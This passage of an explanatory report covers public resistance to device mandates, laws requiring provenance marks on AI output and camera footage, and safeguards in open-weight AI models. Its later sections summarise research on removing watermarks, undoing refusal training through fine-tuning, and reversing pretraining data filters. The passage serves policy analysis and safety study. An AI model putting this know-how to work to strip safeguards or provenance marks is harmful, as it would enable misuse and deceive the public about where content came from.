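A compulsory system can therefore lack an off switch and report a person's location without causing a lasting backlash. These systems activate only in narrow circumstances and serve a purpose that users can see. However, we cannot infer from them how often mandates succeed, because they are well known for having survived.

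Proposals that failed in private are also missing from the record. India's request to preinstall the Aadhaar app stayed private for about two months, and officials elsewhere have probably dropped similar ideas after a few meetings with manufacturers. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than the public cases suggest.

### The seat-belt interlock, 1973 to 1974

American drivers once defeated a safety mandate that involved no surveillance. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring new cars to have either automatic crash protection, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that came on when someone in the front seat was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or buckling it behind them, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

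From August 15, 1973, NHTSA required an interlock in all 1974 models. The engine would not start unless sensors detected that someone had sat down and then fastened the belt. The agency had paid for only one known study beforehand, which used rental cars. Drivers in the study wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with reminders alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

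The interlock increased belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer. The advantage shrank as owners disconnected the interlock, which also irritated people who wanted to idle the engine or move the car a short distance.

Members of Congress received a lot of angry mail about the interlock requirement. The House voted 339 to 49 to end it, as Time's *SAFETY* reported. The resulting law, dated October 27, 1974, came 14 months after the rule took effect. It barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds, as the U.S. Code (2009) records. The short reminder that replaced them barely affected belt use. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of rental-car drivers with the new reminder wore their belts, against 12.8% of those with no reminder.

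The seat-belt interlock failed because it obstructed millions of people every day, even though it raised belt use at first. It kept no record of drivers and sent no data to anyone. A nudity filter or 3D printer that often blocks harmless uses could provoke the same anger, even if it sent no data.

Americans later accepted a duty to wear seat belts when it came from state laws instead of the interlock. By 1992, these laws covered 93% of the population, and by the early 2000s about 75% of people wore belts. The Transportation Research Board attributes the interlock's failure partly to its rapid introduction, before the public believed in belts and before engineers had tested the system properly in the field.

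### What surveys found

Scanning has more public support than its record suggests. *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,062 people chosen to represent the German population. Each person judged six scenarios in which preinstalled software searched their pictures or text messages for evidence of crime. The scenarios differed in whether the search took place on a device or in the cloud, and in whether the police or a company investigated suspected matches.

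| Purpose of the scan | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% |
| Terrorism | 61.2% |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% |
| Drug use | 33.3% |

Respondents gave almost the same answers whether the software searched a device or the cloud, although security experts treat that boundary as crucial. Respondents were more willing to accept investigation by the police than by a company. Neither a warning about mass surveillance and false suspicion nor an argument in favor of scanning significantly changed their answers.

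Even among the 848 people who approved of at least one scenario, 54.6% said they were worried or somewhat worried about misuse. Because approval fell steeply from child abuse to drug use, a government could not cite the 65.2% figure to justify extending a scanner to other crimes.

Surveys about COVID-19 apps show how much support depends on the way an app is described. Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States early in the pandemic. They found that 74.8% would probably or definitely install a contact-tracing app, and 67.7% would keep one that phone companies had installed automatically, provided they could remove it. The most common objection, chosen by 42%, was that the government might continue the surveillance after the epidemic. People who completely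 trusted their government were about 26 percentage points more likely to support the app than those with no trust in it. About 40% of those who agreed to take part did not get past a comprehension check, so the results cover only people who had shown they understood the app.

*Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing* found much less enthusiasm in France, one of the more supportive countries in the earlier study. Of 1,003 French people surveyed, only 19.2% supported a contact-tracing app and 50.3% were reluctant.

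Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Apps Against the Spread*, surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China that summer. In Germany, 37% were likely to use a tracing app, compared with 32% in the United States and 80% in China. Apps that enforced quarantine were less popular in all three countries. These figures are averages across many hypothetical apps, including some that sent data to the police or private companies. The British respondents in Altmann and colleagues' survey had read about an app whose data only the National Health Service could see. That difference, along with the later date of the survey by Utz, Becker and colleagues, probably explains part of the gap in support.

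Apple and the EU's governments dropped compulsory or automatic scanning for a purpose that most Germans in the survey accepted. A 2021 poll in eight European countries for ECPAT, a group that fights child sexual exploitation, found that 68% of respondents supported scanning even if it reduced privacy. Its questions set child protection directly against privacy and did not explain particular risks, which may have raised the figure. But Geierhaas and colleagues got nearly the same result in Germany with more detailed questions, so framing alone does not explain the support.

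A majority that mildly approves of a mandate can still lose to a smaller group that cares more. In the German survey, 114 people rejected scanning in every scenario and 80 accepted it in every one. These counts don't measure political activity, but they show that people with the firmest opinions were more often opposed, even though average opinion was favorable. All these surveys predate the Sanchar Saathi order and Britain's nudity filter, and people may answer differently about a phone they already own.

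### When information leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one explanation for why people object. In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer.

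In *When PETs misbehave*, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) apply the theory to client-side scanning. They treat the warrant requirement, which Abelson and colleagues also stress, as one of the conditions for giving police access to private messages. A universal scanner removes that requirement. Encryption and hashing limit how much the authorities see, but they do not restore it. The scanner also gives the authorities information about people it does not report, because the lack of a report implies that it found nothing illegal on their phones.

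The theory predicts that people will tolerate a flow of sensitive data if it suits its setting and resist one that doesn't, even if it looks harmless. eCall fits this prediction, since a crash victim would want an ambulance to know where to go. The two German surveys fit it too. In one, respondents preferred the police to a company when the purpose was fighting crime. In the other, by Utz and colleagues, respondents were less willing to use a health app if it sent data to the police. The surveys used different comparisons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

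Balsa and Shvartzshnaider acknowledge that contextual integrity is biased toward existing norms. A new flow of information may break a norm and still be justified if it serves the people involved better. Levy and Robinson make this kind of argument when they point out that scanning can protect users from receiving abuse images they never asked for. The theory also cannot explain the seat-belt interlock, which moved no information, or predict whether people who object will win.

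### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's contact-tracing system is a documented case of scope creep. The government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later offered a small wearable token as an alternative. Both used Bluetooth to record nearby devices, did not track location, and stored the encrypted records locally for 25 days. The developers published the app's code. Officials assured the public that they would use the data only for contact tracing. In October they announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter public venues, and by December more than 70% of the population had joined.

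On January 4, 2021, Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. Their power came from the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them order people to produce almost any data. The next day Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the program, admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he had "not thought of" the code when he gave his earlier assurance. The police had already used the data in a murder investigation, according to RSIS's *Coronavirus* (2021).

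Abelson and colleagues had good reason to worry about updates that widen a scanner's targets, but in Singapore an older law gave the police access to the data without any change to the software. Outside experts could not have discovered this by reading the published code.

Within a month Parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data could face two years in prison, and agencies had to delete it after the pandemic, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, said in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021) that he would have preferred contact tracing only. His party supported the bill anyway because it gave people more protection than the existing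 law. The police did not access the data from February to August 2021, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

The disclosure hurt trust without reducing the number of people who joined. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 4,097 patients and caregivers at a Singapore hospital over eight months. Respondents' comments were most negative in January 2021, but by mid-February more than 90% of older respondents and over 80% of younger ones were using TraceTogether, which they needed to enter shops and hospitals. Singh passed on reports that some people turned Bluetooth off once they were inside. This would have made the app useless for tracing, though the official count would still have included them.

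### Who can organize against a mandate

In *Countermobilization* (2023), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach. SoRelle (2025), in a review also titled *Countermobilization*, summarizes his three conditions that can turn discontent into a rollback. Opponents need a motive, usually the expectation of losing something substantial. They also need the means to organize and keep going, and an opportunity, such as a legislature or court that might take their side.

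This account fits the difficult cases better than any of the six explanations alone. Millions of car owners dealt with the interlock every morning and could write to a member of Congress who wanted their votes. India's phone makers had money and access to officials, and opposition politicians could object in parliament, which was in session. Russians had similar reasons to dislike MAX but little opportunity to defeat it. South Korean children bore most of the burden of monitoring and could not vote, while their parents gained control.

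The theory may also explain why governments offer exemptions. Linux developers were a small group, but they had a clear grievance, legal drafts and a sympathetic senator in Colorado. Legislators could exempt them without giving up the age signal. Owners of 3D printers had a grievance too, but exempting them would have defeated the purpose of the law, and they lacked the votes to block it.

Patashnik's conditions are easy to find once everyone knows who won. A fair test would measure the opponents' resources before a mandate is announced. His evidence also comes from American politics, and he identified backlashes from New York Times articles published between 1960 and 2019, so policies that drew little attention could be missing from his data too. SoRelle questions whether his definition of backlash is too broad, since it covers interest groups that are only defending their money. She suggests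 reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. That would exclude much of the phone makers' lobbying, and it is hard to explain what happened in India without that lobbying.

Britain's nudity filter can test both theories because its outcome is not yet known. Contextual integrity predicts more resistance to the age check than to the filter, because only the check makes adults hand over information. On Patashnik's account, adults who lack a suitable card or document have a motive to object but little organization. Apple and Google have ample resources, but they have already promised part of what ministers want, and the main opposition parties have criticized the government for moving too slowly. A law that survives with concessions on age checks therefore looks more likely than a complete withdrawal.

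## Provenance marks in cameras and AI models, 2024 to 2027

Laws that require AI systems and cameras to mark their output have caused much less public anger than laws that require filters or scanners. The marks help viewers tell whether a picture, video or recording came from a camera or an AI model. California, the EU, China and India require some form of marking, and most of the objections have come from the developers and websites that have to comply.

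### Signed metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organizations set up in 2021. When a camera, an editing program or an AI service saves a file, it writes a short provenance record and computes a hash of the content. Unlike a perceptual hash, this hash changes if anyone alters a single pixel.

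The software then signs the record and the hash with a secret key, which usually belongs to the company behind the device or program. An editing program can add its own signed record and keep the earlier one, so the file carries its history. To check a file, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the matching public key, and checks the signer's certificate much as a browser checks a website's.

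A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture from another source.

Metadata is also easy to lose. Websites that re-encode uploads to save space often drop it. If they copy it to the new file, its hash no longer matches the altered pixels. A screenshot contains none of the original's metadata. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, in a description they had to open.

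### Watermarks

A watermark can survive re-encoding because it is part of the picture or sound. The generator makes many changes too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a detector can read. The pattern usually holds a few dozen bits, enough for an identifier but not for an editing history. Under the C2PA standard, the identifier can point to a full record stored online, which lets software recover metadata that a website removed.

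Editing a picture damages some of the watermark's bits, so a detector has to accept imperfect matches. Suppose a watermark has 48 bits, and each has a 50% chance of matching in an unmarked picture. The table shows how the risk of a false match grows as the detector allows more mismatched bits.

| Bits that must match | Chance that an unmarked picture passes |
|---|---|
| 48 of 48 | 1 in 281 trillion |
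| 44 of 48 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 40 of 48 | 1 in 605,000 |
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 |

At the most tolerant setting, a detector that checked a billion ordinary photographs would wrongly label about 360,000 of them AI-generated. The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the bits behave like independent coin tosses. Apple's NeuralHash did not meet this assumption on pictures of faces.

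Good watermarks survive ordinary handling well but are more vulnerable to deliberate removal. In 2023 Fernandez and colleagues reported in *The Stable Signature* that their detector recognized more than 90% of generated pictures after 90% of the image had been cropped away, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked pictures and used an AI model to reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one watermarking method, while simpler attacks removed no more than 3%.

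California's legislative staff were more pessimistic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy" and warns that screenshots, file compression and Photoshop can strip marks fairly easily. That is true of weak watermarks but not of all watermarks. The committee's warning about forgery is harder to answer. Someone can run a real photograph through an AI system that adds only a watermark, then cite the mark to dismiss the photograph as fake.

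Both techniques work best when a company runs the AI model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that adds the marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, added the watermark in a separate step, which users could skip by disabling one line of code. Fernandez and colleagues built their watermark into the model's weights, but other researchers later removed it by training the model further.

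Signed metadata has a different problem when the model runs on a user's own computer. If the signing key comes with the download, anyone could copy it and sign any picture in the developer's name. The developer could keep the key on a server and sign pictures on request, but then the model would no longer work fully offline.

### California's law in order of effect

California first tried to regulate AI models, platforms and cameras together in 2024, with Buffy Wicks's bill *AB3211*. It would have required platforms to label content "unknown provenance" if they could not detect its origin, and to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic. From 2026, new cameras would have had to offer watermarks. Ball objected in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* that the bill could hamper open-weight models and mandate "annoying notifications".

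AB 3211 did not become law. Legislators instead passed Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which covered only large AI providers. A year later, Wicks extended it to platforms, hosting sites and cameras in AB 853. The Assembly passed an early version of AB 853 by 58 votes to 2, and the Senate then removed several duties on platforms and camera makers, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The camera rules were also delayed until 2028.

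| Start date | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it |
| September 30, 2026 | All other providers of AI systems publicly accessible in California | The same, under SB 1000 |
| January 1, 2027 | Platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it to users, and do not knowingly strip it |
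| January 1, 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Do not knowingly offer models that add no mark |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders | Add a hidden mark by default, and give users a choice about it |

An AI provider's mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The act does not cover text. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and only public prosecutors can seek it. For AI providers, platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) does not apply this daily count to hosting sites, so their total penalties may be much smaller.

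The platform rules could apply to private messages. They cover "mass messaging" services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once, and WhatsApp allows groups of about a thousand. If the rules apply to encrypted chats, WhatsApp could detect the marks only on users' phones. This would technically be client-side scanning, but the result would go only to the person viewing the picture.

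Wicks wrote another bill to keep the marks attached. The California Legislature's *AB 2713* (2026) would bar platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download. It would also let platforms supply the data separately, in a format people could not easily attach to unrelated content. Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the new laws, apparently referring to this bill.

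### What hosting sites must know

Under the 2025 text, a hosting site "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures". The rule covers any website or app that offers a model's weights or source code for download, free or for a fee. It applies to Hugging Face, the best-known library of AI models, and, because the definition has no minimum size, to a university site that offers the same files.

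The act does not define "knowingly". A site that has never examined a model can plausibly say it did not know that the model added no mark. That defense would be difficult if the site had received a credible complaint or if the uploader's description advertised unmarked output. The word therefore protects small sites from having to test thousands of models, but it also gives every site a reason not to test them, because a site that learns a model adds no mark can no longer lawfully host it.

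The Build, a blog for software engineers, expects hosting sites' lawyers to avoid judging models one by one. The sites could instead filter uploads, block visitors from California, or accept models only from people who vouch that the models comply. The last option would take the site little effort, but a volunteer might decline to make a legal promise about a law they do not understand.

The rule for hosting sites also depends on what the law requires of developers. Before SB 1000 removed the user threshold, the act covered perhaps a dozen companies, by The Build's estimate, and a hosting site had to worry only about their models. Now a hobbyist who publishes a modified image generator has the same basic duties as Google, and from January a site that knowingly hosts a noncompliant model also breaks the law.

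### The dispute over SB 1000

Becker introduced SB 1000 to fix his law before it took effect. He argued that the 2024 text did not accurately describe the leading marking technologies and did not require marks to follow common standards. Platforms did not have to read marks that didn't follow such standards, so some marks would never have reached viewers. The bill also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, because Becker feared that people would assume every unlabeled picture was real.

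The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1. When the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on June 16, no organization had registered opposition, but several wanted amendments. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the bill made developers police their customers. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the sponsor of AB 853, objected to losing the visible label, which it considered the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

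The sharpest dispute was over a license clause. Under the 2024 law, a large provider that learned a licensee had disabled the hidden mark had to revoke the license within 96 hours, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. Companies with signed contracts and legal departments could manage this. SB 1000 would have shortened the deadline to 72 hours and extended the duty to everyone who published a model.

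In late June GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. They argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable, which lets people build on one another's work without fear of losing permission, and that a developer could not obey the clause without breaking that promise. They added that the clause was unnecessary because the act already directly covered anyone who modified a model and offered it to the public.

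In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected the objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends open-source licenses. He argued that the AI systems in wide use are not open source, and that the companies had not named one whose distribution the law would prevent. He wrote that permissive licenses such as MIT's let a distributor add conditions, so a developer could add California's. The GPL, a license that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, ends automatically for anyone who violates it. If the law makes it impossible to comply with the GPL, the license already requires people to stop distributing the software.

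Kühn is right that a developer can write different terms for its next release. But those terms would not bind people who already hold copies under an irrevocable license, such as the one Black Forest Labs used for an image generator in 2024. He also concedes much of the coalition's point in his answer on the GPL, since a rule that forces everyone to stop sharing a program is hardly compatible with open development.

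The clause had less practical effect than either side suggested. June amendments limited it to violations by an "identifiable" licensee and stated that providers did not have to monitor anyone. The Build concluded that the duty to end licenses would mean almost nothing for a developer who posts a model publicly and never learns who downloads it. It also argued that the ban on passing on copies remained unworkable, because open licenses exist to stop one developer from cutting off all downstream users.

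Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. The final text no longer requires providers to revoke licenses. Morrison Foerster explains that a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules has 72 hours to either end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies, and to tell the provider which it did. If the licensee does neither or does not reply, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general.

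This largely resolves the conflict with open-source licenses. A license is permission from the copyright holder, and it has never protected anyone from other laws. The state can now order a downstream developer to stop without making the original developer withdraw a permission it promised to keep in place. One drawback is that a volunteer who learns of a violation may have to report a fellow developer to a prosecutor.

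The signed law also lets small developers direct users to somebody else's checking tool instead of running their own. It requires a mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as is technically feasible, which leaves open how hard removal must be. The Build says that, for open-weight models, the law could be read either as dropping the requirement under the feasibility clause or as making it illegal to publish the models. A court could choose something in between and require developers to build in the best available watermark, but not hold them responsible when a skilled user removes it.

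### The EU, China and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article's start date was August 2, 2026, the same as California's. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

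The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other duties but not from Article 50. California did the opposite with age signals, exempting open-source operating systems from its law. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details of Article 50. According to GitHub, the code makes allowance for open-source development by letting developers meet their responsibility for later users by describing good practice in the model's documentation. GitHub's coalition wanted California to copy this approach. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the academics who chaired the code's working group on marking said that the European and Californian rules were aligned, though only California requires a developer to report a licensee.

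China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the provider's name and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check uploads for it and warn viewers about content that seems AI-generated, even if the label is missing. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label after accepting responsibility for labeling it, but the provider must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

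In October 2025, India's IT ministry proposed that labels cover at least 10% of an AI-generated picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. Technology companies objected that this was rigid and hard to apply. The final rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, require a prominent label but set no minimum size. They also require permanent metadata where technically feasible, and large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer.

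### Who objected, and why so few others did

In California and India, companies and developers secured most of the changes. They bear the costs and have lawyers who read bills. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, notes that more than 250 organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter in the summer of 2026 defending open-weight AI. Slater argues that duties should match what a developer knows and controls, and warns that open-source groups need legal and technical expertise to make that case in time. This pattern fits Patashnik's account of who can organize against a mandate.

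One explanation for the public's silence is that a provenance mark identifies the AI system a picture came from without reporting anyone, and most people lose nothing if others know which system it was. A dispute over assistive technology supports this explanation. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with ALS or cerebral palsy may use an AI voice because they cannot speak. A mark on the recording would label their own words as synthetic and could reveal a disability they had not chosen to disclose.

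Becker first responded by requiring the mark to state that the system was assistive, which dealt with the first problem but made the second worse. The signed law exempts assistive systems until January 2029, after which their marks must include that statement. So a group representing users objected when a mark revealed something personal, even though the mark sent no report to the authorities.

Another explanation is that few people notice the marks. Many color laser printers, an older example, print faint yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that the dots on one Xerox model encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. Most owners did not protest, even though such dots can link a document to the printer's owner, because they did not know about them.

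India's experience also suggests that visibility matters, since the large label was the part the government gave up. But the companies that objected to it had commercial reasons to keep their products attractive, so their objections are weak evidence of what ordinary users would have tolerated. China kept its visible labels, but public opposition is risky there. The California case can't be used to separate the two explanations, because its marks are both hidden and, for most users, impersonal.

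### Cameras that sign photographs

The camera rules will affect people who never use AI. From 2028, a new phone sold in California must by default add a hidden mark to what it records, giving the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time. The camera section does not require the owner's name or the location, but it does not forbid makers to add them. Users can choose whether to include the mark, an option that many of the disputed mandates lacked.

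Most phones already store the model and time in a photo's metadata, and often the location. Anyone can edit that information, but a signature makes it hard to deny. If a camera signs all its photos and videos with the same key, the signature could also let an investigator match an anonymous protest video to holiday photos that the owner posted under their own name, which the required details alone would not allow.

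Google says its Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, uses a new key and certificate for each picture so that nobody can link two pictures through their signatures. California's law does not require that design. Its 2025 text excludes anything inside a digital signature from its definition of personal provenance data, even though it defines a signature as something that identifies "the user or entity" behind a statement. The law bars platforms from knowingly removing signatures that follow a common standard, so a signature that identified a photographer would stay with the picture.

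Until now, social networks have accidentally protected some users by discarding metadata. From January 2027, large networks must keep the metadata that isn't personal. They can still remove personal details such as a location or an owner's name, but they will have to distinguish between the two kinds of data in every file.

The off switch may also become less useful as marks spread. Becker worried that visible AI labels would make people trust everything without one. Camera marks could instead make viewers doubt unsigned video, because they would expect genuine footage to carry a signature. A witness to police violence who turns the mark off for safety would then struggle to be believed.

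## Safeguards in AI models that people run themselves

A provenance mark can identify a model's output, but it cannot stop the model from helping someone break into a computer or modify a virus. Most of developers' safeguards against such misuse work only while the model runs on their own servers. A company that hosts its model can screen requests, close an abusive user's account and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. It gives up these powers when it publishes the model's weights, or trained parameters.

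*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consequences of releasing a model's weights. It was written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. After a release, the developer cannot see who uses the model, trace misuse to a person or make anyone install a fix. The developer also cannot undo the release, whereas a company with a closed model can still open it later.

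Many people choose open models because the developer has no such control. An organization can keep sensitive records on its own premises, and researchers can examine the weights directly. A model on a person's own computer also offers the privacy that critics of phone scanners wanted to protect, because nobody else sees what the user asks it.

### How capable open models are and what they run on

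The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will therefore probably be available in a downloadable model within a year.

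Few people could run the most capable open models at home. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so each one takes about four bits. The table applies the same ratio to smaller models.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Many laptops |
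| 70 billion | 35 GB | A high-end workstation or one data-center chip |
| Nearly 3 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | At least 18 data-center chips with 80 GB each |

A running model needs more memory than this. Most people who use a model as large as K3 will therefore probably rely on a hosting company, which can monitor use and suspend accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced groups pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models. But a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for people who could not remove them themselves.

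### Training a model to refuse

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, a phase called pretraining. They then train it further on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the model and leaves it unchanged gets the same refusals as a user of the hosted version, so a law that required this training would somewhat reduce casual misuse. However, refusal training changes how a model responds more than what it has learned, and users can undo it with a little more training, known as fine-tuning.

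In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they searched for the settings that weakened refusals most, but discarded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more detailed and convincing help. After the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74. Smaller experiments on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

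Two of the nine methods used harmless training data, to imitate a business adapting a model for its own work. Both also weakened refusals, though much less. A law that made it an offense to remove a safeguard would therefore have to distinguish deliberate removal from a side effect that the business might never notice.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents that contain it from the pretraining data. Unlike the filters that governments have wanted on phones, this filtering never examines anything that belongs to the user.

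O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored many of them. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

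The researchers tested the models on facts that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they built versions that were harder to game. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or pieces of words, from scientific papers on the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it soon undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics.

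When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant passage, it could use the information as well as an unfiltered model could. Adding circuit breaking fixed this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the tests measured factual recall, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

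Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the "Deep Ignorance" filter in ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

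Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when the data is easy to get. They used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data for some. The filter worked better on larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered models made only 36% of that gain. On other proteins, the filtered models made 99% of the unfiltered models' gain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had found that filtering also worked better on larger language models.

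When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on the proteins they had removed, it regained nearly all of the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. The proteins came from a public database, so an outsider would not need to spend $200,000 to do the same. A filter's durability therefore seems to depend on how hard the removed material is to find, so filtering suits rare weapons expertise better than subjects anyone can look up.

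Filtering training data also works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency to write abuse does not depend on particular facts.

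### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open models. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and simulated practice tasks, but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

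Moonshot tested the released model and a similar version trained without the cuts on finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks and the uncut version 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking.

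The effect was modest but fitted Moonshot's aim. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on the same test, but the released version did not. These scores are for the model as Moonshot shipped it and are little guide to what it could do after someone trained it further.

Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. A model that is good at finding bugs to fix also has much of what it needs to exploit them. Because information about software flaws is easy to find, this filter is closer to the protein experiment than to "Deep Ignorance".

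### Training meant to resist later changes

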